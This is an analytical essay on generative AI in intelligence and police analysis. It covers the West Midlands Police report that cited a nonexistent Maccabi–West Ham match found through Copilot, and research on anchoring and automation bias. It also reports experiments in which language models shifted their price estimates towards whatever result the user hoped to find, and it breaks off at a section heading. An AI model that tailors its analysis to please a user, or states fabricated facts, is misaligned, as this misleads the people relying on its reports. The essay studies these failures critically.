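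Grades help only if the analyst traces a claim to its origin. A respected newspaper that repeats an anonymous post deserves a good grade for accurately reporting that the post exists, but the post may still be false. Circular reporting can also distort the number, because a report gets a 1 when other sources confirm it. Five copies of a rumour could raise its grade unless someone first finds out that they are copies. Even an A does not rule out deception, because a previously reliable source can pass on a lie in good faith.

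Software can find many of the copies. DFRLab's *How Russian content sought to influence Armenia’s electoral information space* (2026) found that about 60% of the material that crossed into Armenian outlets in 2026 was republished word for word from Russian news agencies. The copies scored 0.99 for similarity, where 1 is identical. A retrieval system could group such articles and count them as one source.

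Rewording is harder to detect, and language models have made it easy. *Propaganda Forensics* (2026) examined 84 propaganda websites and found that 50 had published traces of the instructions given to a model. One article included a note that the writer had completed the task "Talk About Putin Positively". These traces can link sites that share no sentences, but a more careful operator would leave none. A looser similarity test could also flag honest reports, because two witnesses to the same event produce similar accounts.

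### Who wants this believed?

When software cannot determine where a claim began, an analyst can ask who first made it, how they could know and what they would gain if she believed it. Under American standards, she should already consider a source's access and motivation, and possible deception by an adversary.

A model can help with the first of these questions. Claude's answer about Volnoye included a warning that every report it had found came from Russian state media quoting the defence ministry, and that it could not find independent confirmation. But the position of such a warning matters. When NPR asked about a false story of Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France, Meta AI presented the claim as a report by the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. The warning that no government had confirmed the numbers came in the sixth paragraph, and a second model asked to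 shorten the answer might well drop it.

Motive alone does not prove a claim false. Russia's defence ministry has reason to announce captured villages, and some of its announcements are true. Norland's government would gain from a false rumour of closure, but it would also gain from a false denial, so its motives don't tell the analyst whether the closure is real. She needs evidence that Norland would find hard to fake, such as satellite pictures of the barriers or changes to the guards' leave. Until she has it, she can tell the minister that all five reports of a closure trace back to one statement by a Norland official.

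## How did a football match that never took place enter a police intelligence report?

False claims can also enter an intelligence report when no adversary is involved. In October 2025 West Midlands Police wrote a report on the risks of a football match in Birmingham between Aston Villa and Maccabi Tel Aviv, an Israeli club. According to the report, Maccabi had last played in Britain on 9 November 2023, against West Ham United. That match never took place. An employee of the force had found the claim in a search with Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot.

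Many accounts blame Copilot for the ban on Maccabi's supporters at the Birmingham match, but the local body that advised the ban did so eight days before it considered the police report. The official inquiries describe police using Copilot to search for information, not to draft the report. OECD's *AI Hallucination in Police Report Leads to Fan Ban and Public Apology* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, states that police did use it to draft the report and that false information in the report led to the ban. The page labels this summary as AI-generated.

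### Seven weeks from search to report

Craig Guildford (2026), then the force's chief constable, gave the dates in a letter to MPs. On 5 September 2025 the force's intelligence manager used Copilot to research when Maccabi had last played in Britain. The silver commander, who was in charge of the tactical plan, received the result by email that day, and it went into the plan. On 17 September the intelligence manager presented it at the first "gold" meeting, which dealt with strategy. The silver commander then included it in the written report, dated 23 October.

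By then the nonexistent match had been in the force's papers for almost seven weeks, and each new document made it look more official. Unless the plan mentioned Copilot, an officer reading it would have assumed that a colleague had established that the match took place.

The claim would have been easy to check. Commsrisk's *When Hallucinogenic AI Costs You Your Job* quotes Lord Mann, the government's adviser on antisemitism, telling MPs that West Ham beat the Greek club Olympiacos 1–0 on that date and that he thought Maccabi had been playing a Ukrainian team. If he was right, the false claim may have combined two real matches, which is a familiar kind of error for a language model.

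Mann also said he would have expected a proper intelligence report to draw on a conversation with London's Metropolitan Police about how the fans had behaved. That conversation would have exposed the mistake. If the match had been real, the Met could have provided some of the most useful evidence available, because British officers would already have dealt with the same supporters.

### The ban came before the report

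Birmingham City Council issues the safety certificate for a match, and a safety advisory group that includes the police advises it on the conditions. West Midlands Police at first planned to admit Maccabi's supporters. According to *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), a report by MPs on the Home Affairs Committee, the force changed its position mainly because of its assessment of the disorder in Amsterdam in November 2024, when Maccabi played Ajax.

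The silver commander briefed the advisory group orally on 7 October. Two days later the group's chair asked for clearer reasons to exclude the fans, and the gold commander replied by letter on 10 October. On 16 October, after another oral briefing, the group advised that Maccabi should receive no tickets. Its chair wrote to Aston Villa the same day.

The prime minister publicly called this the wrong decision. The group met again on 24 October to reconsider it, and its chair asked the police for written information that was "robust and capable of carrying the weight which may be placed on it". The force responded with the report that mentioned the West Ham match. The ban remained, and the 6 November match went ahead without away supporters.

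Sir Andy Cooke, then the chief inspector of constabulary, examined recordings of the oral briefings. In *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026), he found the first briefing materially accurate apart from a detail about burning flags, and the second free of the errors in the force's written documents. The force's account became less accurate as the demand for justification grew. Cooke found inaccurate statements in the gold commander's letter of 10 October, and more in the report of 24 October.

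The Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), the police watchdog for England and Wales, describes the sequence differently, saying that the briefing presented on 24 October "underpinned the decision to ban Maccabi fans". The briefing cannot have caused advice the group had given eight days earlier. But the group was meant to be reconsidering the whole question, so the briefing may have helped to keep the ban in place, and in that sense the two accounts are compatible.

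The false match probably did little to bring about the ban, though it could have influenced the police before they wrote the report. Cooke says the inaccuracies would have been in the commanders' minds when they decided to recommend the ban. But the force had the Copilot result while still planning to admit the fans, and a visit to London with no reported trouble would, if anything, have been a reason to let them come.

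### The eight inaccuracies

Cooke listed eight inaccurate statements in the written report. Seven of them concern events in Amsterdam.

| What the report claimed | What Cooke found |
|---|---|
| Maccabi's last match in Britain was against West Ham on 9 November 2023 | There was no such match; an interviewee said the claim came from a Copilot search |
| The police response in Amsterdam involved 5,000 officers over several days | He found no evidence for this; the force's own records gave about 2,000, and Dutch commanders told inspectors 1,200 |
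| More than 200 of the visiting fans had links to the Israeli Defence Forces | The force had merged several sources and stated the result as fact |
| About 500 to 600 fans apparently set out to target Muslim communities | Fans targeted individual Muslims and pro-Palestinians, not residential communities |
| These fans tore down Palestinian flags | Dutch police said that one flag came down; official reports record three incidents involving flags |
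| They committed serious assaults on Muslim taxi drivers | One official report mentions a single alleged assault on one driver; other taxis suffered damage |
| They threw innocent members of the public into the river | Members of a pro-Palestinian group apparently threw one Maccabi supporter into a canal |
| Several Dutch officers suffered injuries in a sustained confrontation | One officer suffered hearing loss |

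All seven claims about Amsterdam made the disorder look worse or the fans more threatening. If the mistakes had been independent, and as likely to play down the danger as to exaggerate it, the chance of all seven exaggerating it would have been 1 in 128. They were not fully independent, and Cooke did not list every error, but the pattern fits his conclusion that confirmation bias affected the force's assessments. He found no evidence that antisemitism, political interference or malign intent had influenced any individual officer.

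Language models also make several of these kinds of errors. The Dutch commanders told inspectors that they had mentioned 5,000 officers, but about an Israeli national team's match in Paris. If so, someone attached the figure to the wrong event. Guildford gave MPs a different explanation, calling the figure a "professional assumption".

Cooke attributed only the West Ham match to AI, but the Home Affairs Committee says it saw confidential evidence that some of the force's key claims about Amsterdam also originated in a Copilot query, and that some of this material was already in the gold commander's letter of 10 October. That letter claimed that people had been thrown into the river and that the disorder had targeted Muslim communities.

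If the committee is right, AI-generated material reached the advisory group six days before the group advised the ban. The committee did not publish the evidence or identify exactly which claims came from Copilot. Its list of questionable statements also includes the figure of 2,000 Dutch officers, which Cooke traced to the force's record of what the Dutch had said. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how many of the seven errors about Amsterdam came from Copilot.

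### Whether Copilot showed a source

The published accounts of the search do not include the question the intelligence manager typed, Copilot's answer or any links that came with it. It is therefore unknown whether Copilot cited a source for the match.

A Microsoft spokesperson said Copilot gives answers "with linked citations" and encourages users to review the sources, according to Gizmodo's *British Police Used Microsoft Copilot for Faulty Report That Led to Ban*. This describes how Copilot normally works, but does not show what appeared on the screen in September. Microsoft also said it could not reproduce the error. That is weak evidence that Copilot did not make the error, because the company had to ask the force for more information and the same question can produce different answers on different days.

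*Police chief blames AI for banning Maccabi Tel Aviv fans*, a news story reposted on Newswav, says the AI search found social media posts about the match. Guildford had earlier told MPs that the claim came from "social media scraping". The two statements may have the same origin, and neither Cooke nor the MPs confirm that such posts existed.

Checking Copilot's sources would have helped in some cases but not others. If Copilot gave no link, the missing citation should have been a warning. If it linked to a page about a different match, the intelligence manager could have found the error by reading the page. But if it linked to a post that described a match between Maccabi and West Ham, the citation would have supported the claim. Only a second source, such as either club's list of results, would have shown that the post was wrong.

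### The checks that failed

The force relied heavily on a video call with Dutch police commanders on 1 October, which nobody recorded. The officer who took part made handwritten notes, wrote them up in an email eight days later and did not keep the originals. Inspectors could not establish exactly what the Dutch commanders had said, or how the officer had understood it.

One remark from the call shows how an accurate report can still mislead. The force told MPs that the Dutch police had said they never wanted Maccabi to play in Amsterdam again. The Dutch police confirmed this, but told the committee that their reason was the confrontation between the fans and local people, not just the fans' behaviour. Without that explanation, the remark sounds like a judgement on Maccabi's supporters alone.

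Better evidence was available. A letter from Amsterdam's mayor in November 2024 and a Dutch inspectorate's report in May 2025 gave broadly the same account as the Dutch police. Guildford suggested to MPs that politicians had put pressure on the Dutch police to change their account, but both documents predate the dispute in Birmingham. West Midlands Police also appear not to have contacted forces elsewhere that had dealt with Maccabi's fans more recently.

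The force's written evidence also gave too little weight to a threat to the visiting fans. In early September the force had received intelligence, which it rated high-confidence, of tension in the area and calls for local people to "arm themselves". The Home Affairs Committee found that the evidence given to the advisory group concentrated on the danger from Maccabi's supporters. The group's assessment could therefore have been unbalanced even if the information about Amsterdam had been accurate.

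Some of the material in the final report had not passed through the force's dedicated intelligence structure, and the officer in charge of intelligence for the operation took no part in preparing the report. As a result, Cooke says, the force did not properly validate everything it relied on. But sending all the material through that structure might not have stopped the West Ham claim unless a colleague there had verified it, since the claim came from the force's own intelligence manager.

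People outside the force did not catch the errors in time either. West Midlands Police had commissioned the UK Football Policing Unit to review its intelligence and decisions. That review is dated 21 October, two days before the date on the written report, so it cannot have checked the final text. MPs found that the advisory group failed to challenge the police, although much of what happened in Amsterdam was on the public record.

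The elected police and crime commissioner, whose job includes holding the chief constable to account, told MPs on 1 December that he was satisfied with the chief constable's confidence in the intelligence. In the same session he quoted at length from the Dutch inspectorate's report, which contradicted the force's account.

### Two denials and a correction

The force had time to trace the source of the West Ham claim before anyone questioned it in Parliament. In *Policing Minister to CC Craig Guildford*, Jones (2025) mentions that she had earlier asked for an urgent account of where the intelligence came from. Guildford replied on 28 November, three days before he first appeared in front of the committee.

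At that hearing, on 1 December, he blamed "social media scraping" for the false match. When an MP asked whether this meant an AI search, he said no. The committee recalled him on 6 January 2026, and he told it, "We do not use AI". He said an officer had found nothing in the football intelligence systems and had then "basically Googled" the answer, according to Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error behind decision to ban*. Commsrisk reports that an MP also asked whether the claim came from Google's AI-generated results, and was assured it had been a basic search.

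Guildford also told Cooke's inspectors that the force had not used AI to prepare the report. Another interviewee told them that the match had come from Copilot and called it "an AI hallucination".

Guildford says he learned about the Copilot search on Friday 9 January, while the force was preparing its response to the inspectorate. He corrected his evidence in a letter dated 12 January. In the passage PC Gamer quotes, he wrote that he and his assistant chief constable had until then understood that the match "had only been identified through the use of Google". In a later letter, he confirmed that a football officer had also run a Google search, but did not say whether it found the same match.

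The MPs concluded that Guildford had not intentionally misled them. They had seen evidence that the use of Copilot was unauthorised and that staff had not initially told him about it. But people in the force knew about it by 6 January, and the MPs criticised his "remarkable lack of professional curiosity" in failing to establish the facts during the five weeks between the hearings.

Copilot did not contribute to this second error. Guildford repeated what his staff had told him, much as the commanders had repeated the claim about the match. In both cases, the claim reached an outside body before anyone had traced its origin. A copy of the search saved with the claim could have settled the question before the first hearing.

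### Retirement, suspension and misconduct notices

On 14 January, the date of Cooke's letter, the Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, announced that she had no confidence in Guildford (Parallel Parliament, *West Midlands Police Debate*, 2026). Guildford retired later that month.

His temporary successor, Scott Green, switched Copilot off across the force. The JC, a Jewish newspaper, reports that Green expected the force to use AI again, but only once it had guidelines and he was satisfied he knew what had happened. Green also accepted that there had been confirmation bias. Switching off Copilot could prevent another fictitious match from that source but would not correct the bias.

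On 26 August 2026 the IOPC announced that it was investigating the conduct of five people and had notified them. It said there was an indication that three of them (Guildford, one senior serving officer and one staff member) may have committed gross misconduct. It is investigating the other two, both senior serving officers, for possible misconduct.

The allegation against Guildford is that he may have failed to ensure proper scrutiny of the briefing. The senior officer, who had a leading role in compiling it, allegedly failed to make sure it was accurate. The staff member allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and then did nothing to help keep it out of briefings.

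These are allegations, and the IOPC stresses that a notice does not necessarily lead to disciplinary proceedings. When it announced the notices, it had not yet decided whether anyone had a case to answer. But the notices show that the IOPC is examining the people who compiled and oversaw the briefing as well as the person who allegedly used AI. How to divide responsibility among them is a question that applies to official assessments more widely.

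The inspectorate's final report followed in September. According to Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026), the report recommends new College of Policing guidance on AI in intelligence work. It would also require chief constables to set up robust quality checks on any intelligence product or risk assessment made with AI. Members of safety advisory groups would get guidance telling them to declare their use of AI and always have a person verify its output.

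A rule on declaring AI use would have helped in Birmingham only if it had applied from the first search. The silver commander wrote the report almost seven weeks after the intelligence manager used Copilot. He could have declared its use only if he knew about it, and the published accounts do not establish whether the email or the plan mentioned it.

### How much difference did Copilot make?

Without the West Ham match, the report would still have contained seven inaccurate claims about Amsterdam and a one-sided account of the risks, and the advisory group had already advised a ban. On Cooke's evidence, the false match was mainly a sign that the force was not checking its material. Lord Mann could easily disprove it from the football results, whereas MPs and inspectors needed Dutch records and interviews to test the other claims.

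The MPs' confidential evidence suggests that AI played a larger role. If Copilot also supplied claims about Amsterdam, it contributed to the part of the assessment that changed the force's mind. Officers would also have found it harder to question a claim that violent fans had attacked Muslims than an odd detail about West Ham, because the claim matched what they already believed.

The claim about the river shows why the force needed better checks. The force had reviewed official Dutch reports that a Maccabi supporter had been thrown into the water, but it wrote in its own report that Maccabi fans were the attackers. Whether Copilot or an officer introduced the mistake, the force could have caught it by comparing the sentence with documents it already had.

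## What does working with these tools do to an analyst's judgement?

An AI tool can distort an analyst's judgement even if everything it writes is accurate. It may give her a conclusion before she forms her own, leave out an explanation she would otherwise have considered, or agree with whatever her question implied. Over several years she may also lose skills she no longer practises. Researchers have mostly studied these effects in members of the public, students, office workers and doctors, so their results may not fully apply to intelligence analysts.

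### Starting from a draft

Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to the first figure or answer one sees. In the classic demonstration, published in 1974, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had people watch a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then estimate what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median estimate was 25% for people who saw 10 and 45% for those who saw 65, although the number had nothing to do with the question.

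Professional experience gives limited protection against the influence of an irrelevant number. In a 2006 study by Englich, Mussweiler and Strack, German legal professionals threw loaded dice before sentencing a shoplifter in a hypothetical case. Their sentences averaged about eight months after they threw a nine and about five months after they threw a three.

Suppose the Norland analyst, working alone, would put the chance of a closure at 45%, a "realistic possibility" on the British scale. A model's draft uses the word "likely", which she takes to mean about 70%. She thinks this is too high and settles on 57.5%, halfway between the two figures. That still counts as "likely", so the minister reads the model's word even though the analyst believes she has corrected it. The CIA's planned AI co-workers, which would help draft key judgements, could often put analysts in this position.

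A model's draft contains relevant information, so it may be sensible for an analyst to move her judgement towards it. But if she and the model read the same reports, and she read the draft before forming her own view, her agreement is weak evidence that the draft is right. If both judge an event "likely", a supervisor should not count this as two independent opinions.

The wording of a summary can also influence an analyst's judgement. Reyna and colleagues (2014) gave intelligence agents, students and other adults 30 risky choices, describing the same outcomes sometimes as gains and sometimes as losses. The agents' choices depended on the wording more than the students' did, and the agents were more confident. The study did not involve AI, but it suggests that "nine in ten border guards have stayed at their posts" and "one in ten border guards has deserted" could lead an experienced analyst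 to different conclusions.

### Following wrong advice

In 2003 two accidents with American Patriot missiles killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, attribute them partly to faults in the system's automated identification of aircraft, and partly to an organisational habit of relying on the automated settings, which is an example of automation bias.

People can also trust a machine too little, which researchers call algorithm aversion. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected its output.

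Horowitz and Kahn ran an experiment with about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and used features such as tail shape to decide whether each was friendly or hostile. They then usually received a recommendation from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", and could change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the recommendation was right.

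People with a moderate amount of knowledge and experience of AI were the most likely to change their answers after AI advice. They did so at an estimated rate of 25%, compared with 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. If they are right, a short introductory course on AI could make analysts trust it more than they should.

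The pattern is less certain for the highest scorers, because only 25 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly. Changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake, since some of the advice was right. Participants who got none of the practice questions right changed their answers more than 25% of the time after AI advice, compared with 18% for those with perfect practice scores. It makes sense for people who are bad at a task to take more advice.

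Kahn and colleagues later gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 university-educated people of similar age from the earlier study. They report that cadets followed incorrect AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the comparison group in 9.0%. Judging by the number of trials, both percentages appear to include trials in which the advice was correct. When the researchers counted only trials with incorrect advice and adjusted for differences such as practice scores, they estimated that cadets followed the advice in 8.3% of trials and the comparison group in 18.2%.

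They also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, which would make distrust a far bigger problem than automation bias. This figure is probably much too high, because participants counted as rejecting the advice if they did not change their answer, and the totals appear to include people whose first answer already agreed with the advice.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training in decision-making and AI may explain why the cadets did better. That is possible, but the groups also differed in other ways. The cadets took the test three years later, after ChatGPT had made AI familiar, and they were much better at the task, getting 77% of the practice questions right compared with 52% for the public. With only two possible answers, 52% is little better than guessing, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. The statistical adjustment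 should deal with some of this, though five practice questions measure ability only roughly.

The cadets did rely more on an adviser described as well tested. They changed their answers 8.5% of the time when the researchers said it had "undergone extensive testing and training" and 4.6% when they said it was still in testing. Whether it was a person or a machine made almost no difference. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, but the description was no guide to accuracy in the experiment, because the researchers randomised whether the advice was right in both cases. An agency that labels a tool "approved for analytic use" should therefore expect analysts to rely on it more, whether or not the testing covered questions like theirs.

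All participants in both experiments had to answer for themselves before they saw any advice. Someone who asks a chatbot first may find its answer harder to resist. Shaw and Nave (2026), of the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, studied what they call "cognitive surrender", in which people adopt an AI's answer with little scrutiny. In three experiments, 1,372 people solved reasoning puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer, and many could consult a chatbot. The researchers secretly controlled whether the chatbot was right.

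In the first experiment, people with an accurate chatbot scored 25 percentage points higher than people without one, and people with a faulty chatbot scored 15 points lower. Using the chatbot also raised people's confidence, even when it had misled them. Paying participants for correct answers and giving them feedback did not remove the effect.

On those figures, a chatbot would raise the average score as long as it was right more than 37.5% of the time, because 0.375 × 25 equals 0.625 × 15. One that was right 90% of the time would raise it by 21 points. This is a strong argument for using such a tool when all questions matter equally, but a weaker one in intelligence, where one wrong answer about a ship's cargo can matter more than many correct ones about its route.

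Making the tool more accurate doesn't remove automation bias. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. An analyst who has found no mistakes in 50 summaries has less reason to expect one in the next.

A survey of people's ordinary work points in a similar direction. Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), mostly at Microsoft, surveyed 319 knowledge workers, who described 936 occasions when they had used generative AI. Workers with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, and workers with more confidence in themselves reported more. The survey relied on self-reports and could not establish cause. Some workers may have trusted the AI and thought less because the task was easy.

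### Considering fewer explanations

American standards require analysts to assess plausible alternatives. If the Norland analyst asks a model for them, it might list three: the government intends to close the crossing, it is bluffing to gain an advantage in the trade talks, or it plans to restrict only lorries. She could spend a day weighing these and never consider a fourth, that an official who opposes the closure leaked a rejected draft to embarrass the minister.

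An analyst who might have thought of only two explanations alone could still benefit from a model's list. The larger risk is that every analyst who asks receives a similar list. Doshi and Hauser (2024) found a similar effect in an experiment in which 293 people wrote very short stories. Readers rated the stories better when the writers had received ideas from a language model, especially if the writers were less creative to begin with, but those stories were also more alike. The participants were not analysts and had no evidence to weigh, but an intelligence agency also relies on its analysts to think of different possibilities.

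If three analysts work independently and each has a 20% chance of missing the correct explanation, the chance that all three miss it is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. If they all choose from the same model's list, the chance could be close to 20%. Discussing the draft would not help much then, because none of them would have the missing explanation to contribute.

Disagreement between analysts is itself useful evidence. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (Allen and Peterson, 2026) describes a project in which 29 research teams analysed the same data to answer the same question. Their estimated odds ratios ranged from 0.89, a slight negative effect, to 2.93, a large positive one. Neither expertise nor prior beliefs explained the spread. Someone who read only one team's paper would not have known how heavily the answer depended on reasonable choices of method. If all 29 teams had used the same AI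 model, their results might have been much closer together without being any more reliable.

### Leading questions

Language models tend to agree with their users, a fault researchers call sycophancy. One likely cause is training on human ratings, since people often give higher ratings to answers that match their views. In most tests of sycophancy, the user states an opinion. Allen and Peterson instead tested whether a model's analysis changes when the user only mentions the result she hopes to find.

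The researchers created five years of price data for 50 imaginary hospitals, 18 of which merged with others. Because they made up the data, they knew the right answer. The mergers eventually raised prices by about 8% in cardiology, 10% in maternity and 7% in emergency care, and had no effect in three other departments. The average rise across all six was about 4.2%. Finding this effect took some skill, because the increases appeared gradually and the data also contained seasonal swings, random shocks and missing entries.

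Fourteen models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI analysed the data by writing and running code. Some prompts said the user wanted to "determine" whether hospitals raise prices after a merger, some said the user wanted to "show" that they do, and some said the user wanted to "show" that they do not. Everything else stayed the same. The researchers repeated each prompt 15 or 30 times per model, then ran the test again with the hospitals relabelled as shops, for a total of 2,160 answers.

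The models that were most accurate with the neutral prompt often changed their answers the most. When the user wanted to show that prices had not risen, estimates from Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 fell sharply towards zero. The opposite prompt generally pushed estimates up. Allen and Peterson measured the change as a share of the neutral estimate, so a fall from 4% to 1% would count as a 75% reduction.

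They suggest that the same abilities may produce both results. A capable model can analyse the data in several defensible ways and is good at inferring what the user wants, so it can select the method that gives the answer the user would welcome. A weaker model may be able to use only one method.

One objection is that a person who writes "I want to show that prices did not rise" is asking for the best case for that view, and the models provided it. Allen and Peterson reply that a helpful analyst could present the findings sympathetically without changing the estimate. Their reply is convincing about the estimate itself. In practice, it also matters a great deal whether the answer discloses that other methods gave a different result, and their scoring did not measure this.

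The finding that wording changes the answers is more secure than the link between accuracy and pliability, which is based on only 14 models, several of them from the same companies. A bad model can also score well on stability, because one that reports a 15% price rise whatever the prompt would count as perfectly stable. GPT-5.2 extracted the results from the answers, although a research assistant checked 46 of them and mostly agreed. The working paper cautions that the pattern may differ in tasks that require unstructured judgement, as most intelligence questions do.

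Even so, the results count against one of the main hopes for these tools. *The Future of Intelligence Analysis* (2024), by SCSP and the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, suggests that language models could be better than analysts at weighing large amounts of information "without cherry picking based on pre-existing biases". A model has no career or earlier assessment to protect, but it can still pick the evidence that suits the user, and the bias then comes from her question.

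An analyst can ask a leading question without meaning to. "Summarise the evidence that Norland will close the crossing" sounds routine, but it steers the model towards evidence for a closure. If she already expects a closure, she is more likely to word the request that way. The answer will then seem to confirm her view, and she may become more confident without having learned anything new. Confirmation bias, which Cooke found in the West Midlands assessments, would become harder to notice because the supporting text would appear to come from outside her own thinking.

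Allen and Peterson recommend asking the same question in neutral, supportive and hostile forms. The Norland analyst could ask whether the crossing will close, then ask for the case that it will and the case that it won't. If the model's estimate stays at about 60% each time, it probably doesn't depend on the wording. If it moves from 80% to 30%, she should not use any of the three figures.

### Losing skills, or never learning them

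The best-known evidence that AI can erode an expert's skill comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths during colonoscopies. The doctors used the AI for some examinations but not others. The researchers compared only the examinations done without AI, from the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

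Before they began using AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of patients (145 of 648). The doctors were experienced specialists, and the drop appeared within months.

The study was observational, so something else may have changed at the same time, such as the mix of patients or the doctors' workload. Spotting a growth on a screen is also a different skill from judging whether a customs official is telling the truth. If anything, a loss of skill would be harder to detect in intelligence analysis. A clinic can count adenomas every month, but an agency may wait years to learn whether an assessment was right, and may not keep a record of which assessments analysts wrote without AI.

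There is also evidence that people can learn from AI. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied more than 5,000 customer-support workers who received suggested replies from a language model. The suggestions helped new workers most, and workers who had used them kept some of their improvement when the software stopped working. The company had good data on which replies solved customers' problems, so the model could pass on the habits of its best staff. Intelligence agencies have much less data on which of their analysts' habits lead to accurate judgements.

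Junior analysts may be at greater risk than the experienced doctors, because they might never acquire the skill. At the workshops in Canberra and Washington behind SCSP's report, practitioners warned against tools that show analysts only the most relevant material. They saw expertise as a by-product of sorting through reports, including ones only loosely related to the question. An analyst who has read two years of dull reports from Norland's border posts may know that Post 7 cancels leave every December because of holiday traffic. A colleague who has read only summaries could mistake the same order for a sign of closure.

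Analysts also learn by having their work corrected. SCSP describes review by supervisors as a way to develop analysts' skills, yet participants in the same workshops saw it as slow and inefficient, and hoped AI would streamline it. Both views may be right. If a program fixes a junior analyst's draft before her supervisor reads it, he will save time but won't see that she confused an assumption with a judgement, or explain the difference to her. Research at the National Intelligence University in 2024 found that effective intelligence work depends not only on individual ability but also on asking questions, sharing information and considering other points of view. A junior analyst who takes her questions to a chatbot gets less practice in all three.

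This worry is reasonable, but there is little direct evidence for it. An agency could start collecting some by having new analysts occasionally write an assessment without AI and comparing their progress with that of earlier recruits.

### How much should analysts hand over?

People who want intelligence agencies to use AI disagree about how much of the thinking it should do. Devanny, Dylan and Grossfeld argue in *Generative AI and Intelligence Assessment* that the most prudent role for generative AI is as a "co-pilot". They accept that it makes errors and imports biases, but think it can free time-pressed analysts to apply their expertise, tacit knowledge and "sense of reality". The colonoscopy and workshop evidence raises a problem for this view, because analysts may gain some of that tacit knowledge from the routine work the co-pilot would take over.

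SCSP wants agencies to move faster. It calls their present concerns about AI "well-founded", but argues that managers should prepare for what the technology will do in three to five years, and warns that rivals may gain an advantage if they don't. It also describes a dilemma in which an agency may act on patterns no person can verify if it uses AI, but may miss a real threat that only the AI could have found if it refuses.

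SCSP does not estimate which of these mistakes would do more harm, and the answer probably varies by task. Missing one intercept among millions is a serious risk, and software that flags intercepts for a person to read does little harm if it makes a mistake. A model that drafts the key judgement helps less, because the analyst could write the sentence herself in a few minutes, and it exposes her to anchoring where her own view matters most. The argument for speed is therefore much stronger for searching than for judging. That argument also assumes that better models will be better analysts, which Allen and Peterson's results give some reason to doubt.

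Another approach is to treat the use of AI as delegation. *AI and Expertise*, published in the CIA's journal under the pen name Martin, describes intelligence as already a delegation by decision-makers, who cannot attend a foreign government's meetings or inspect its missiles themselves. If an analyst's use of AI is a further delegation, she has an advantage over the minister, who cannot observe Norland's cabinet, because she can usually open the customs official's report. She delegates the reading because she is short of time, so she can still read the parts on which her judgement depends.

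A more radical view is that the language model becomes a co-author of the analyst's reasoning. Satellites and search engines gave analysts more material to think about. A language model can also suggest how to interpret the question, which explanations deserve attention and how to structure the argument, and it can do so each time the analyst revises her draft. By the end, neither she nor her supervisor may be able to tell which ideas were hers. The evidence on anchoring and cognitive surrender supports the claim that a model can have this much influence. But the word "co-author" could mislead if it suggests that the model understands the argument or could defend it to a minister.

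Some proposals would make this influence harder to limit. *Emergent Intelligence* (2025), also in the CIA's journal, proposes replacing the traditional intelligence cycle with a real-time exchange in which collection, analysis and distribution happen at the same time. This could get urgent warnings to commanders sooner. But if a model updates the assessment continuously, an analyst has no obvious moment to write down her own view before she sees the model's.

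### Using AI as a critic

In the most hopeful proposal, the analyst writes the judgement and the model looks for faults in it. She would then form her own answer before seeing the model's, as participants in the aircraft experiments did. SCSP suggests using AI to detect fallacies, test long-standing assessments and generate scenarios. *LLMs to Fill the Void*, an essay on forecasting failures, describes IARPA's REASON programme as a "logic checker" of this kind.

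AI could also speed up structured analytic techniques, which are set procedures for testing an argument. SCSP says that many analysts skip them because they take too long. In one technique, the analysis of competing hypotheses, the analyst lists several explanations and compares each piece of evidence with all of them. The customs official's sighting of a draft order, for example, fits both a real closure and a bluff, so it does little to show which is true. With 6 explanations and 40 reports, a language model could make all 240 comparisons within minutes.

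It is less clear whether the technique itself works. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) had some of a group of 50 intelligence analysts use it on a problem, without AI, and compared their work with that of the others. Analysts trained in the technique did not follow all its steps. The evidence that it reduced confirmation bias was mixed, and it may have made their judgements less consistent. Software would complete every step, but it would not correct an analysis that left the right explanation off the list, and an analyst might trust a full table too much.

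The pliability that Allen and Peterson found could be useful in a critic. A model that readily produces arguments for whatever an analyst wants can produce a strong case against her own view if she asks for one. The Norland analyst, who wrote "likely", could ask for the case that the crossing will stay open. The response might include two points: the official saw only a draft, and the minister has not signed it. She should read the response for its evidence, as she would a barrister's speech, and ignore any probability in it.

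An AI critic can also be wrong. If it raises ten objections to every draft and nine of them are trivial, analysts will learn to skip the list. They may also accept a confidently worded objection that has no basis. When AI systems rechecked their own claims about research papers, they withdrew most of the wrong ones but also a few that were right. An analyst who drops a sound warning because a model criticised it makes the same mistake as an analyst who accepts a false warning.

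An agency could test the idea with old cases whose outcomes it knows but its analysts do not. One group would write a judgement and then receive the model's objections, another would start from the model's draft, and a third would work without AI. The agency could then compare how many explanations each group considered and how accurate its probabilities were. It would need to choose cases that were not in the model's training data, since training on the outcome would make the model seem a better critic than it is.

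## Can a human reviewer catch the errors?

Officials usually answer concerns about AI errors by promising that a person will check the output. The CIA's plans for AI co-workers and the British police inspectorate's recommendations both keep a person involved. The protection this gives depends on the share of errors the reviewer finds and how long she has to look. No intelligence agency appears to have published either figure, but an invented example shows why they matter.

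### A brief of 40 claims
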